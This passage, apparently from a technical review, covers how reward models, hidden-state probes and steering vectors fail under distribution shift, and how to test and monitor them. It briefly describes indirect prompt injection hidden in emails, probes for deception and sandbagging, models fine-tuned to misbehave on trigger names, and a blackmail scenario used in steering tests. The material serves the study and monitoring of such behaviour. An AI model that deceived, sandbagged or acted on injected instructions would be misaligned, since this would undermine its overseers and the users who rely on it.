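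Wu and Choudhury (2025) describe another method, DIAL, in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*. The reward model has a second output, the critic, which learns to distinguish labelled old texts from unlabelled new ones. The underlying language model learns to produce hidden states that the critic cannot tell apart, while the reward output keeps learning from the old labels. If the hidden states of the two sets overlap completely, the reward output no longer has to work on unfamiliar states.

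The table compares DIAL with ordinary fitting and with a reward model fitted on labels from the new texts. The first three rows give accuracy and the last gives rank correlation.

| Fitting data and new texts | Ordinary fitting | DIAL | Fitted on new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 0.621 | 0.661 | 0.659 |
| Formal rewrites to original Reddit posts | 0.671 | 0.703 | 0.727 |
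| Ten labelled safety examples to the full dataset | 0.845 | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| Short argument fragments to long essays | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

When only the language changed, DIAL matched the reward models fitted on new labels. It closed little of the gap between short fragments and long essays, where adding a plain text-prediction loss worked about as well (0.562).

None of these tests involves a policy that changes during training, which there is reason to expect will be harder. Making the old and new hidden states overlap doesn't ensure that good new answers end up where good old answers lie. If half the answers in each set are good, the sets also overlap perfectly when good and bad are swapped, which reverses the ranking. Reinforcement learning is also supposed to change the share of good answers. If 20% of the old answers and 80% of the new ones are good, making the sets indistinguishable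 forces many good new answers to look like bad old ones.

R2M, the method of Huang and colleagues, gives the reward model the policy's final-layer hidden states as well as the text. After each policy update, the researchers train the layer that outputs the score and a small module that combines the two inputs. They freeze the rest of the reward model, which reduces the computation needed. For each prompt, they form a training pair from the answers that the reward model itself scored highest and lowest, treating the highest-scoring answer as the better one. An extra term in the loss spreads the scores apart.

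R2M improved win rates, although this procedure could easily reinforce existing mistakes. If the reward model overvalues long answers, the longest answer wins and becomes a training example for the same error. With Llama-3-8B as the policy, however, R2M raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.4% to 34.5%, and the answers became about 8% shorter. On summaries with Pythia 2.8B, the win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%.

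Giving the reward model the hidden states without training it to use them lowered the win rate on summaries to 50.6%. Training only the scoring layer on the reward model's own rankings, without hidden states, helped on chat (31.0%) but reduced the win rate on summaries to 66.9%. The combination evidently matters, though it's unclear why training on the model's own rankings works so much better with hidden states.

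Huang and colleagues also tested the reward model on labelled comparisons from the UltraFeedback dataset. Its accuracy rose from 72.3% to 78.6% after training alongside the Llama policy. This is encouraging because the labels didn't come from the reward model. But the policy being trained didn't write the answers being compared, so the test doesn't measure the reward model's accuracy on the outputs where over-optimisation occurs.

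### Does the reward model need the same base as the policy?

Developers often download a reward model that scores well on a benchmark instead of fitting their own. However, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the RewardBench benchmark correlated with worse results after reinforcement learning.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder benchmark, *RewardBench 2*, and tested how well it predicts reward models' performance in use. They first used 113 reward models for best-of-N sampling, in which an unchanged policy writes 16 answers and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with their average results on other tasks.

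Then they used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, a model descended from Llama 3.1 8B. Benchmark scores predicted the results poorly. Reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good results if they came from the same line of models as the policy. Some with higher scores did much worse because they were built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares Tulu's original base but had different later training. Results were also worse when the reward model was fitted on prompts from a different collection than those used in reinforcement learning.

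A smaller shift in outputs may explain why reward model errors do less harm in best-of-N sampling than in reinforcement learning. Choosing among 16 answers makes any particular answer at most 16 times as likely as before. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, so the policy can shift to answers on which the reward model's errors are much larger.

A reward model can still help when its base differs from the policy's. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with a reward model based on Llama 3.1, and even without R2M the length-corrected win rate rose from 15.5% to 21.9%. Malik and colleagues tested only one policy, and only reward models that split text into tokens the same way. They advise copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own model, rather than using the published version. Developers who can't do this should at least run a short training trial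 with each candidate.

### Scoring unfinished answers

A reward model can also guide an unchanged language model while it writes. At each step the language model proposes some next tokens, and the system chooses among them by

$$\log \pi(\text{token} \mid \text{text so far}) + \beta\, R(\text{text so far} + \text{token}).$$

This avoids the need for reinforcement learning but creates a second mismatch. The reward model was fitted on people's comparisons of complete answers, and it now has to score incomplete ones, much as an image reward model has to score noisy images.

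Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model fitted on complete answers can give arbitrary scores to unfinished ones. The reward of a complete answer can be written as a sum of contributions from its tokens. The fitting loss depends only on the total, so moving reward from one token to another doesn't change the loss. If a complete answer has a reward of 3, its first half could score 3, 0 or −50 without affecting the fit. In an extreme case, every unfinished answer scores 0 and the reward model has no influence on generation until the last token.

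The theorem concerns what the loss permits, and neural networks usually do something more sensible. When Rashid and colleagues guided GPT-2 with a reward model fitted on complete summaries, the average reward still rose from −0.11 to 1.57. (A separate reward model for complete answers measured the results.)

The proposed remedy is to cut both answers in a comparison to the same length and fit the reward model on the two beginnings, using the label of the full comparison. This raised the average reward to 2.36, but part of that gain came from sampling tokens instead of always taking the best one. With the same greedy choice as the older method, the average was 2.06. On dialogue with Llama 2 7B, the gain was within the margin of error (from −0.97 to −0.88). On the same task, writing ten complete answers and keeping the best gave 0.17, far better than any method that scored unfinished text.

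A year later, *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) showed that inherited labels can also mislead. Suppose the best answer to a prompt and two bad answers all start with P, and a mediocre answer starts with Q. The mediocre answer loses to the best answer and beats the two bad ones. P therefore inherits one win in three comparisons with Q, and the fitted reward model satisfies $\sigma(R(P) - R(Q)) = 1/3$. This puts P about 0.69 below Q, so guidance leads away from the best answer.

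Another approach scores a beginning by the average reward of the answers that the unguided model would write from it. In a second example, P leads to rewards of 6 or −6 with equal chance and Q always leads to 4. The averages are 0 and 4, so this method also ranks Q higher. Q is the better choice if the model continues without guidance, but P is better if guidance can reliably steer the model to the answer worth 6. The averages are correct for unguided continuations, but the system uses them during guided ones.

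The 2025 paper proposes to score a beginning by its best possible completion. It trains the reward model so that the score of a text equals the highest score among its one-token extensions:

$$R(\text{text}) = \max_{\text{token}} R(\text{text} + \text{token}).$$

Applying this rule repeatedly gives the beginning of the best complete answer the same score as the whole answer. To keep the computation manageable, the reward model scores every possible next token at once. The table shows results on 100 summaries by Llama 3.2 1B.

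| How the reward model learned to score unfinished text | Average reward | Total time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.98 ± 0.18 | 2 |
| Fitted on complete answers only | 1.46 ± 0.16 | 32 |
| Inherited labels | 1.56 ± 0.19 | 31 |
| Average of unguided completions | 1.15 ± 0.16 | 29 |
| Best completion | 2.05 ± 0.15 | 5 |

Guidance by the best completion did as well here as training the model with reinforcement learning (2.05), and it was much faster than the other guided methods. On dialogue it scored only slightly higher than inherited labels, 1.80 against 1.63, with standard errors of about 0.18.

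The guarantee behind the method assumes unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible reward model. With real data, taking a maximum favours tokens whose scores are too high by chance. If 1,000 next tokens are all worth 0 and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score will be about 3.2 on average. Most of those tokens never follow that text in the labelled answers, so the data don't directly correct these errors. A builder who can generate several complete answers can avoid the problem by scoring only those.

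### Probes as rewards

A probe can replace the reward model when good labels are expensive. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) did this in *Features as Rewards* to reduce hallucinations in Gemma-3-12B. Gemini 2.5 Pro used web search to label claims in the model's long answers, and the researchers fitted probes to predict these labels from hidden states. Two of the probes found claims that were probably false. The model then had to maintain, retract or correct each one, and two other probes scored its retractions and corrections. Reinforcement learning used these scores as rewards, multiplied by the original model's ratings of whether the text was legible and on topic.

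Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. The researchers estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000.

Training a model against a probe can make the probe stop tracking what it originally measured. Prasad and colleagues reduce this risk by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the policy's text. Updates to the policy then can't change how the frozen model represents a given text. But they still change the text the policy writes, so the probe can be applied to unfamiliar states, as an ordinary reward model is.

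The complete system had 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, but training on the probes' scores accounts for only part of that reduction. The trained policy by itself accounts for 10 percentage points. Another 35 come from inserting corrections into the answer as the model writes it, which makes the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 come from the corrections themselves. Even without the training, the model had roughly 31% fewer hallucinations when given the same monitoring and inserted corrections. The system also generated 32 versions of each correction and used the probes to choose the best.

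The policy showed little sign of having raised its score through a shortcut. It made about as many checkable claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), and most benchmark results hardly changed, though MMLU fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Gemini supplied both the fitting labels and the final verdicts, so any systematic mistakes in its judgments could inflate the result. The researchers also checked a sample by hand.

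Finally, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on the trained policy's own hidden states instead of the frozen copy's. Corrections and retractions chosen with the probes succeeded about as often as before, so a deployed system may not need the frozen copy. This test covered one training run of 360 steps, and they warn that more optimisation could make the probes less reliable. A developer who trains for longer should keep the frozen copy and regularly compare the probes' scores with new labels on the policy's latest answers.

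## Testing a signal on the states it will meet

A small test on the right data would have exposed most of the failures described so far. For a probe, the procedure has six steps:

1. Write down how the fitting states differ from the application states.
2. Label a small sample of application states.
3. Fit the probe on each available dataset, test it on all the others and enter the results in a transfer matrix.
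4. Fit the same kind of probe on the application sample itself. Its performance on held-out cases is the refit ceiling.
5. Compare the probe with cheap baselines: word counts, the model's own confidence and a prompted language model.
6. Report AUROC together with the error rates at the threshold that will be used.

For a reward model, the labelled sample is a set of new comparisons between the current policy's answers, and each cell of the matrix gives the share of comparisons the reward model gets right. Steering vectors need different measurements, described below.

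### Writing down the differences

Suppose a company wants to detect requests for help with fraud. Its invented list might look like this:

| | Fitting states | Application states |
|---|---|---|
| Source of text | Questions written by a language model | Customers' emails and agent logs |
| Token position | Last token of the prompt | Last token of the prompt |
| Length | 20 to 200 tokens | Up to 50,000 tokens |
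| Noise or masking | None | None |
| Model version | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| Interventions | None | Steering vector at layer 20 |

Four rows differ, but only the source of text requires new labels. For the other three, the company can reuse its labelled questions by running them through version 2, running them with the steering vector on, or placing them inside long harmless documents. Changing one row at a time shows which difference makes the signal fail. A final test has to change all four together, because changes that cause no failure alone can cause one in combination.

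### How many labelled cases are enough

If a probe raises no false alarm in $n$ independent harmless cases, its true false positive rate $p$ may still be above zero. The highest rate that is compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Seeing no false alarms in 300 cases therefore shows only that the rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a false alarm. A single false alarm in $n$ cases raises the upper limit on the rate from about $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$.

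The cases must be independent. Suppose 300 messages come from 30 conversations of ten messages each, and scores within a conversation have a correlation of 0.5. The messages then carry about as much information as $300/(1 + 9 \times 0.5) \approx 55$ independent messages, so the limit is above 5%.

Estimating AUROC takes fewer cases. With 50 harmful and 50 harmless texts, an AUROC of 0.80 has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.09. With 200 of each, the margin is about ±0.04. That is enough to tell 0.60 from 0.90, which the diagnosis below requires.

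Missed cases are the hardest to count in live traffic. Suppose a probe flags 300 of 100,000 requests and reviewers find that 60 of these are harmful. They also read 500 randomly chosen requests that the probe did not flag and find no harmful ones. Up to 0.6% of the unflagged requests, or about 600, could still be harmful, so the probe may have caught anywhere from 9% to all of the harmful requests. Builders therefore usually have to write or commission harmful test cases, which should resemble real traffic in everything except the harm.

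### Separating datasets and sources

Most evaluations split their examples at random, so the test examples come from the same sources as the fitting examples. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this inflates a probe's score. The benchmark combines 18 datasets of harmless and malicious prompts. A logistic regression on hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 with random splits and 0.997 on the datasets' official test sets. When Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time, the AUROC was 0.912. Across four models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points.

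A separate classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. Most of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, which allows the same shortcut as the fitting data of Wang and colleagues. But the gap was also large, at 12.5 points, in five datasets that contain a real mixture of both. Reweighting the examples, balancing the classes and removing the directions that identify datasets did not close the gap.

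The AUROC of 0.912 is calculated from the pooled scores of many probes, one for each held-out dataset. If some probes give higher scores overall than others, the pooled AUROC falls even when each probe ranks its own dataset well. The figure therefore reflects both ranking errors within datasets and shifts in scores between them.

Near-duplicates make random splits even less informative. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports 100% accuracy for a text classifier on a random split, where 70.1% of the held-back rows shared their first 50 characters with a training row. Accuracy was 75.5% on a test where most attacks were of three types withheld from training.

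The held-out data should differ from the fitting data in whatever will be new in use, such as the customer, the type of attack or the way of writing. Holding out a topic alone may not be enough. In *Rift* (2026), a probe fitted on lies about geography detected lies about science with an AUROC of at least 0.965 at every layer. However, all the lies came from the same template, and the paper notes that the probe may have learned the template. A stricter test would use one format of deception for fitting and another for testing.

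### Reading a transfer matrix

The matrix below shows invented AUROC values for the fraud probes. In the bold diagonal cells, each probe is tested on held-out cases from the dataset it was fitted on, so each of these values is the refit ceiling for its column.

| Fitted on | Questions | Emails | Role-play | Agent logs | Call transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | **0.97** | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
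| Emails | 0.93 | **0.96** | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Role-play | 0.66 | 0.63 | **0.93** | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Agent logs | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.50 | **0.95** | 0.53 |
| Call transcripts | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.51 | **0.59** |
| The four other datasets | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Word counts, fitted on questions | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Prompted language model | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

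Suppose the company plans to deploy the probe fitted on questions, with a threshold that flags 1% of harmless questions. The next table, also invented, adds its error rates.

| Test dataset | AUROC | Refit ceiling | Harmless cases flagged | Harmful cases missed | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1% | 37% | None |
| Emails | 0.94 | 0.96 | 24% | 7% | The threshold moved |
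| Role-play | 0.62 | 0.93 | 2% | 95% | The direction moved |
| Agent logs | 0.31 | 0.95 | 4% | 99% | A cue reversed |
| Call transcripts | 0.56 | 0.59 | 2% | 97% | The information is absent or the labels are bad |

The probe ranks emails almost as well as a refitted one, so a new threshold will fix the false alarms, but it won't improve the ranking. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, bringing false alarms back to 1% means missing 55% of the harmful emails.

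A refitted probe reaches 0.93 on role-play, so the information is present, but the old probe doesn't detect it. The company should refit the probe or add role-play to the fitting data.

Agent logs also have a high ceiling, but the old probe ranks most pairs in the wrong order. The word-count classifier does the same, so the reversed cue is probably in the vocabulary. For example, words about payments might mark fraud in the questions and routine work in the logs. Flipping the sign of the scores would give 0.69 on these logs, but it might not work on the next batch, which may have a different vocabulary.

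A reversal should also persist after refitting with other random seeds. Stacey and colleagues fitted a top-layer probe on one task and tested it on science questions from another. The probe scored −0.33 with one seed, far below chance, but averaged −0.02 over five seeds.

For call transcripts even the refitted probe is close to chance. The prompted language model reaches 0.85 on the same labels, so the labels are probably sound and the company should try another layer or other tokens. If the language model were also near chance, a second person should check the labels first. (This comparison is worthless if a similar language model wrote the labels.)

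The row for the four other datasets is the best guide to how the signal will perform on a sixth kind of text that nobody has collected yet. The values in that row range from 0.42 to 0.94, so the company can't promise much about performance on new text.

### Where real results complicate the diagnosis

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, computed a refit ceiling for deception probes on Llama-3.1-8B, which is the score a probe reaches when fitted on the target dataset itself. Probes fitted on role-play had an AUROC of 0.706 on reports by a simulated insider trader and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes fitted on those two datasets reached 0.936 and 0.869, so the hidden states did contain the information needed to detect the deception.

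They then asked whether role-play data could have produced a better probe. They broke the states down into 100 principal components, the directions along which the role-play states vary most, and used labelled target examples to choose about 15 of them. A probe fitted only on role-play, but restricted to these components, reached 0.929 and 0.832. So one direction does work in both settings, but ordinary fitting had mixed it with features specific to role-play. A low transfer score with a high ceiling shows that the fitted direction is wrong for the new data, but the two settings may still share a direction that works.

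Without target labels, the improvement was less reliable. Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe each component and rate how well it should generalise. Keeping the top-rated components raised AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on the trading reports, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging.

A ceiling estimated by refitting a probe on the application sample can be too low or too high. A probe refitted on 40 examples may do badly only because 40 are too few, so a builder should also fit one on half the sample and check whether performance is still rising with sample size. The ceiling can be too high if the refitted probe exploits a spurious feature of the sample.

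Cells can be compared within a column but not within a row, because some test sets are easier than others. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) gives an example. At layer 35, a probe fitted on spontaneous deception was right in 93% of held-out spontaneous cases and 98% of instructed ones. A probe fitted on instructed cases was right in 100% of those, so the first probe's higher score there doesn't show that it works better on states it was not fitted on.

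In the same grid, even probes both fitted and tested on spontaneous deception at the last prompt token were only 54% to 58% accurate at all five layers. On answer tokens, accuracy was 91% to 93%, which suggests that the low accuracy came from the token position rather than the labels.

The paper also shows why a matrix should contain AUROC. Probes fitted on the prompts of instructed cases and tested on the answers of spontaneous ones had an accuracy of exactly 50% at two layers and 87% at a third. The paper warns that a probe can put almost every case in one class. Accuracy can't distinguish this from a failure to rank the cases correctly, but AUROC can.

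### Baselines and error rates

A cheap baseline doesn't even have to read the text to show that a test is too easy.

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studies probes for indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an agent reads. The usual evaluation compares moments just after the agent has read an injection with other moments in the same attacked runs. Across six models, probes had an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00 on this test. But a logistic regression on seven numbers, four for position in the conversation and three for text lengths, reached 0.91 to 0.98 without using the model.

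They therefore compared each attack with its clean twin, the same moment of the same task without the injection. The seven numbers fell to between 0.65 and 0.75. In applications the probes had been fitted on, the median AUROC was 0.87, so the probes did detect part of the injection. But at the default threshold of 0.5, they flagged 80% of the clean twins and 98% of harmless notices formatted like an attack.

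Adding clean twins and harmless notices to the fitting data reduced these rates to 17% and 11% and raised AUROC against the twins to 0.98. The old and new probes both scored close to 1.00 on the usual evaluation, so a builder who relied on it would have had no reason to prefer the new one.

In new applications, the improved probe's scores were lower overall. It was better than the standard probe at ranking attacks written as plain text above their clean twins (AUROC 0.85 against 0.78). At the default threshold, however, it caught 58% of the attacks, while the standard probe caught 95%. The standard probe caught more because it flagged most inputs, including 70% of the clean twins. Neither AUROC nor the share of attacks caught would have shown this on its own.

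For a new application, Kale and Vishwanath also tried a threshold that flags 1% of the application's own normal tool outputs. This works if attacks are rare in that traffic, and it fixes the number of alarms, but measuring how many attacks it misses requires labelled attacks. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes testing a threshold by removing duplicates across datasets, fixing one threshold with a low false positive rate, and checking it on each held-out dataset in turn.

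Published work often lacks these comparisons. Of the papers on correctness probes that Stacey and colleagues surveyed, 46% had no strong baseline using the model's own probabilities, and 54% tested only one type of shift.

### Testing a steering vector

A transfer matrix for steering contains changes in behaviour instead of AUROC, and a vector fitted in the new setting replaces the refit ceiling. Five further measurements show whether the vector has the effect it is named for.

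A dose curve shows the behaviour and text quality at several steering strengths, including zero and negative ones. The builder should use some prompts to choose the strength and report results on others. Multipliers for different vectors aren't comparable unless the vectors have the same length.

Measuring the share of examples that a steering vector pushes the wrong way requires comparing steered and unsteered answers to the same prompt. When the model samples its answers at random, some pairs will differ by chance. If the behaviour appears in half of the answers to each prompt, a vector with no effect will seem to suppress it in 25% of pairs. Comparing two sets of unsteered answers gives the baseline for these chance differences. Where the model chooses between fixed options, using log-odds instead of sampled answers avoids the problem.

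Random vectors of the same length as the steering vector show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model. With 19 of them, a useless steering vector has a 5% chance of having a larger effect than all the random ones. This is a fairly weak control, because a random vector rarely lines up with anything the model uses. A stricter control is to shuffle the labels of the positive and negative examples, recompute the vector and scale it to the original length.

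Vectors for unrelated concepts provide an even stricter comparison. Fomin and colleagues steered Gemma-3-27B with emotion vectors in a scenario where the model can resort to blackmail. The effects looked less specific to emotions when compared with those of vectors for cats, weather, sports and geography.

Finally, the builder should run an ordinary benchmark with the steering vector applied at the same strength and to the same tokens as in actual use. A vector that makes a model more honest and worse at arithmetic may still be worth using, but the builder has to report both effects together.

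### Predicting success from the first tokens

Measuring a dose curve for every prompt takes a lot of compute, because each point requires generating and judging a full answer. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the first few tokens are enough. They generated 1.42 million steered answers with three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts. A language model labelled each answer as understeered (the concept is missing), successful, or oversteered (the answer no longer makes sense).

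Success rose with strength and then fell, and the best range varied widely between concepts. Averaged over all strengths, only 11% to 23% of attempts succeeded. Surface features such as emojis or capital letters were harder to produce than personas or kinds of response.

Fan and colleagues generate up to six tokens with steering, then run the same tokens through the unsteered model. Because the text is identical, any difference between the hidden states comes from the steering vector. A set of decision trees uses these differences, at several layers, to predict which of the three outcomes will occur. The first two tokens accounted for over 75% of the trees' measured feature importance.

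The reported scores are macro-F1, which is the average of F1 over the three outcomes. For each outcome, F1 combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of cases found. Mean-difference vectors scored about 0.80 on familiar concepts and 0.72 on 30 concepts left out of the fitting data. Vectors made from probe weights scored 0.68 to 0.74 on familiar concepts and 0.65 to 0.69 on the left-out ones.

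The predictor recognised 87% to 93% of oversteered answers but classified 20% to 37% of successful ones as understeered, so it is better for deciding which strengths to try than for replacing the final check. Fan and colleagues tried the most promising strengths first, up to 20 per prompt, and stopped once the judge confirmed a success. They reached about 98% of the success rate of an exhaustive search with 11% of the tokens. The predictor was also fitted on particular states, so it needs its own test before it is used on another model.

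### Estimating accuracy without labels

Unlabelled application states are usually plentiful, and several methods use them to estimate accuracy. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) propose one called average thresholded confidence in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. If a classifier is right on 94% of labelled examples from the original source, the method sets a confidence threshold that 94% of the same labelled examples exceed. The estimated accuracy on the new data is the share of new, unlabelled examples above that threshold.

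The estimate was within about 5 percentage points of the true accuracy on most of the image and text datasets, but the average error was 7 to 18 points when the new images showed kinds of objects missing from the training data, such as unfamiliar breeds within a familiar class.

The method can greatly overestimate the accuracy of the two-feature probe from the earlier example, which scores texts by $c + 3f$ and flags those above 5. The probe is right on 94% of its fitting data, and 94% of those texts score more than 0.78 away from the threshold. When harmful texts average −1 on format instead of 3, most of them score well below the threshold, so the probe classifies them as harmless. About 96% of all texts then score more than 0.78 away from the threshold, so the method estimates an accuracy of 96%, while the true accuracy is 48%.

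Garg and colleagues prove that the estimate stays correct in a more favourable example, where another feature separates the classes perfectly and keeps its distribution while the spurious feature changes. They also prove that no method can work for every shift, because accuracy depends on the labels of the new states, and the same unlabelled states are compatible with different labels. For example, if a company changes its definition of fraud, the texts and scores stay the same but the accuracy changes. A label-free estimate is therefore reliable only to the extent that its assumption about how states and labels are related holds.

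Agreement between classifiers is another source of estimates. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, compared many neural networks on familiar and new images. Where the networks' accuracy on new images followed a straight line against their accuracy on familiar ones, so did the rate at which pairs of networks agreed, with nearly the same slope $a$ and intercept $b$. Agreement needs no labels, so one can measure $a$ and $b$ from it and then compute

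$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy}) + b.$$

With $a = 0.8$, $b = -0.2$ and an old accuracy of 95%, the estimate is 87%.

If the agreement rates don't follow a line, the method's estimates may be less accurate. On images of cancer tissue from different hospitals, neither agreement rates nor accuracy followed a line, and the average error was about 5 points, compared with 0.3 to 3.9 points on eight datasets where they did.

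This is harder to apply to probes. Baek and colleagues found that the two lines did not match for linear models such as logistic regression. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) reports better results for linear classifiers on the frozen features of an image model, but only when each classifier started from different random weights. The average relative error on corrupted images was 14.6% with different starting weights, and 36% to 37% when the classifiers differed only in the order or selection of their training data. In the latter cases, the classifiers agreed too often on new images. A regularised logistic regression has a single best solution, so if it is trained to convergence, different starting weights give the same probe and agreement is 100%.

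Agreement also fails when all the classifiers share a mistake. Ten probes that rely on the same format will agree on every text where that format leads to a wrong answer. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, try to avoid this by adding a broadly trained outside model as a reference. On image classifiers, this gave an average error of 6.5 points, only slightly better than the 6.7 points for the best method without such a model. For a text probe, a prompted language model could be the reference, provided it makes different mistakes from the probe.

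Even a few labels are a better safeguard than any of these estimates. In the two-feature example, labelling 50 randomly chosen texts would put the accuracy between roughly 34% and 62%, which is imprecise but rules out 96%.

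## Keeping a signal valid in use

A probe that passes its tests can fail later because new users bring new kinds of text or the developer replaces the model. Whoever runs the probe has to watch for changes, reset the threshold when scores shift, and refit the probe when it no longer ranks cases well. Unlabelled traffic is enough to detect a change and harmless requests are enough to reset the threshold, but checking whether the probe still detects harm requires labelled harmful examples.

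### Detecting unfamiliar states

One kind of detector measures how far a hidden state $h$ lies from the mean $\mu$ of the fitting states, relative to how much those states vary. This is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)},$$

where the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. If the entries are uncorrelated, the formula divides each deviation by that entry's standard deviation before combining them. A deviation of 2 then counts as 4 in an entry with a standard deviation of 0.5, but only as 0.2 in an entry with a standard deviation of 10.

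*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) applies this to a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. It averages the token states at the second-to-last layer, measures the distance from that average to the means for safe and unsafe text, and flags the input if both distances are above a threshold. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) instead uses the distance to the nearest familiar examples, and runs statistical tests on the stream of decisions. It sets its alarms by simulation so that at most 5% of streams without a shift trigger one.

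A builder can also train a classifier to tell fitting states from recent ones. They might label 5,000 fitting states 0 and 5,000 recent ones 1, fit a logistic regression on half of each, and compute AUROC on the rest. A value near 0.5 means the classifier found no difference. If the value is clearly higher, the texts the classifier scores highest can help people find out what changed.

### Why these detectors don't measure validity

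Both methods measure how much the states have changed, which may be only weakly related to how much the probe's error rate has changed. The earlier probe has the score $c + 3f$ and a threshold of 5, and harmless texts average 0 on both features. If all harmless texts move by (3, −1), a classifier can tell the old states from the new ones with an AUROC of 0.99. But every score changes by $3 - 3 = 0$, so the false positive rate stays at 6%. If they move by (0.5, 1.5) instead, which is half as far, every score rises by 5 and the false positive rate increases to 50%.

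This problem is worse for the Mahalanobis distance in real hidden states because they have many entries. If 4,096 entries were independent and normally distributed, the states of ordinary texts would lie about 64 from the mean, give or take 0.7. Moving a state by 5 standard deviations along the probe's direction would raise its distance only to about 64.2. Real states vary mostly along fewer directions, so the problem is probably less extreme in practice, but it still exists.

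Changes in rare harmful requests are also almost undetectable in overall traffic. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and attackers adopt a completely new style. A classifier trained to tell new traffic from old would have an AUROC of 0.50005 if it recognised all of these requests but found no other difference.

A signal can stop being valid even when the states don't change. Bank customers may ask the same questions about moving money between accounts as they did last year, while a new scam has made one of those questions a common first step in fraud. The texts and their hidden states are identical, so no detector of unfamiliar states can find the problem.

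### Tests of such detectors

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested out-of-distribution detectors on image classifiers. They trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect pictures of dogs using the Mahalanobis distance. AUROC was only 0.537, because training had not required the classifier to separate dogs from cats. In larger models, keeping only the most useful directions raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. However, choosing those directions required examples of the new images, and directions chosen for one kind of new image worsened detection of other kinds.

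In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) ran a similar test on the hidden states of language models. They fine-tuned two models to answer correctly when a prompt contained certain names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained others. They then trained detectors on easy questions with the first set of names and tested whether they could detect the faulty behaviour on hard questions.

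The best detector, which also used unlabelled test states, had an average AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral 7B and 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. For Llama, averages on non-arithmetic tasks were all below 0.8 and often close to chance. No detector worked across all models and tasks. Using more names made the Mahalanobis detector worse or no better on all but one dataset, which suggests it had partly been detecting the names.

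Shire and Kim show how often a general test for change raises a false alarm. They examined 156 pairs of a model update and a layer, and counted a pair as damaged if the probe's false positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. The table compares three checks on prompts stored before the update.

| Check | Damaged combinations flagged | Undamaged combinations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC fell by 0.05 or to below 0.70 | 2% | 0% |
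| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for any change in harmless scores | 97% | 46% |
| Count of harmless prompts at or above the threshold | 94% | 11% |

Counting is the simplest of the three and gives the best balance, because it measures the quantity the deployer cares about. However, because it works on fixed prompts, it can detect that an update has changed their scores but not that users have started writing differently.

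Published tests on changing traffic can be misleading too. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) notes that its shifted data is mostly harmful prompts, while its reference data is harmless. An alarm may therefore reflect a change in the share of harmful prompts, and the benchmark doesn't measure how much accuracy the classifier loses.

An alarm is best treated as a reason to label a sample of recent cases. A language model can do some of the labelling. Suppose it reviews 10,000 decisions and judges 4% of them wrong. People then review 300 of these and find 8% wrong, while the language model judged 5% of the same 300 wrong. Adding the 3-point difference to the original 4% gives an estimate of 7%. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few human labels with model-made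 ones in a similar way, and reports that this raises alarms sooner and that more accurate labelling models gave tighter bounds.

### Resetting the threshold

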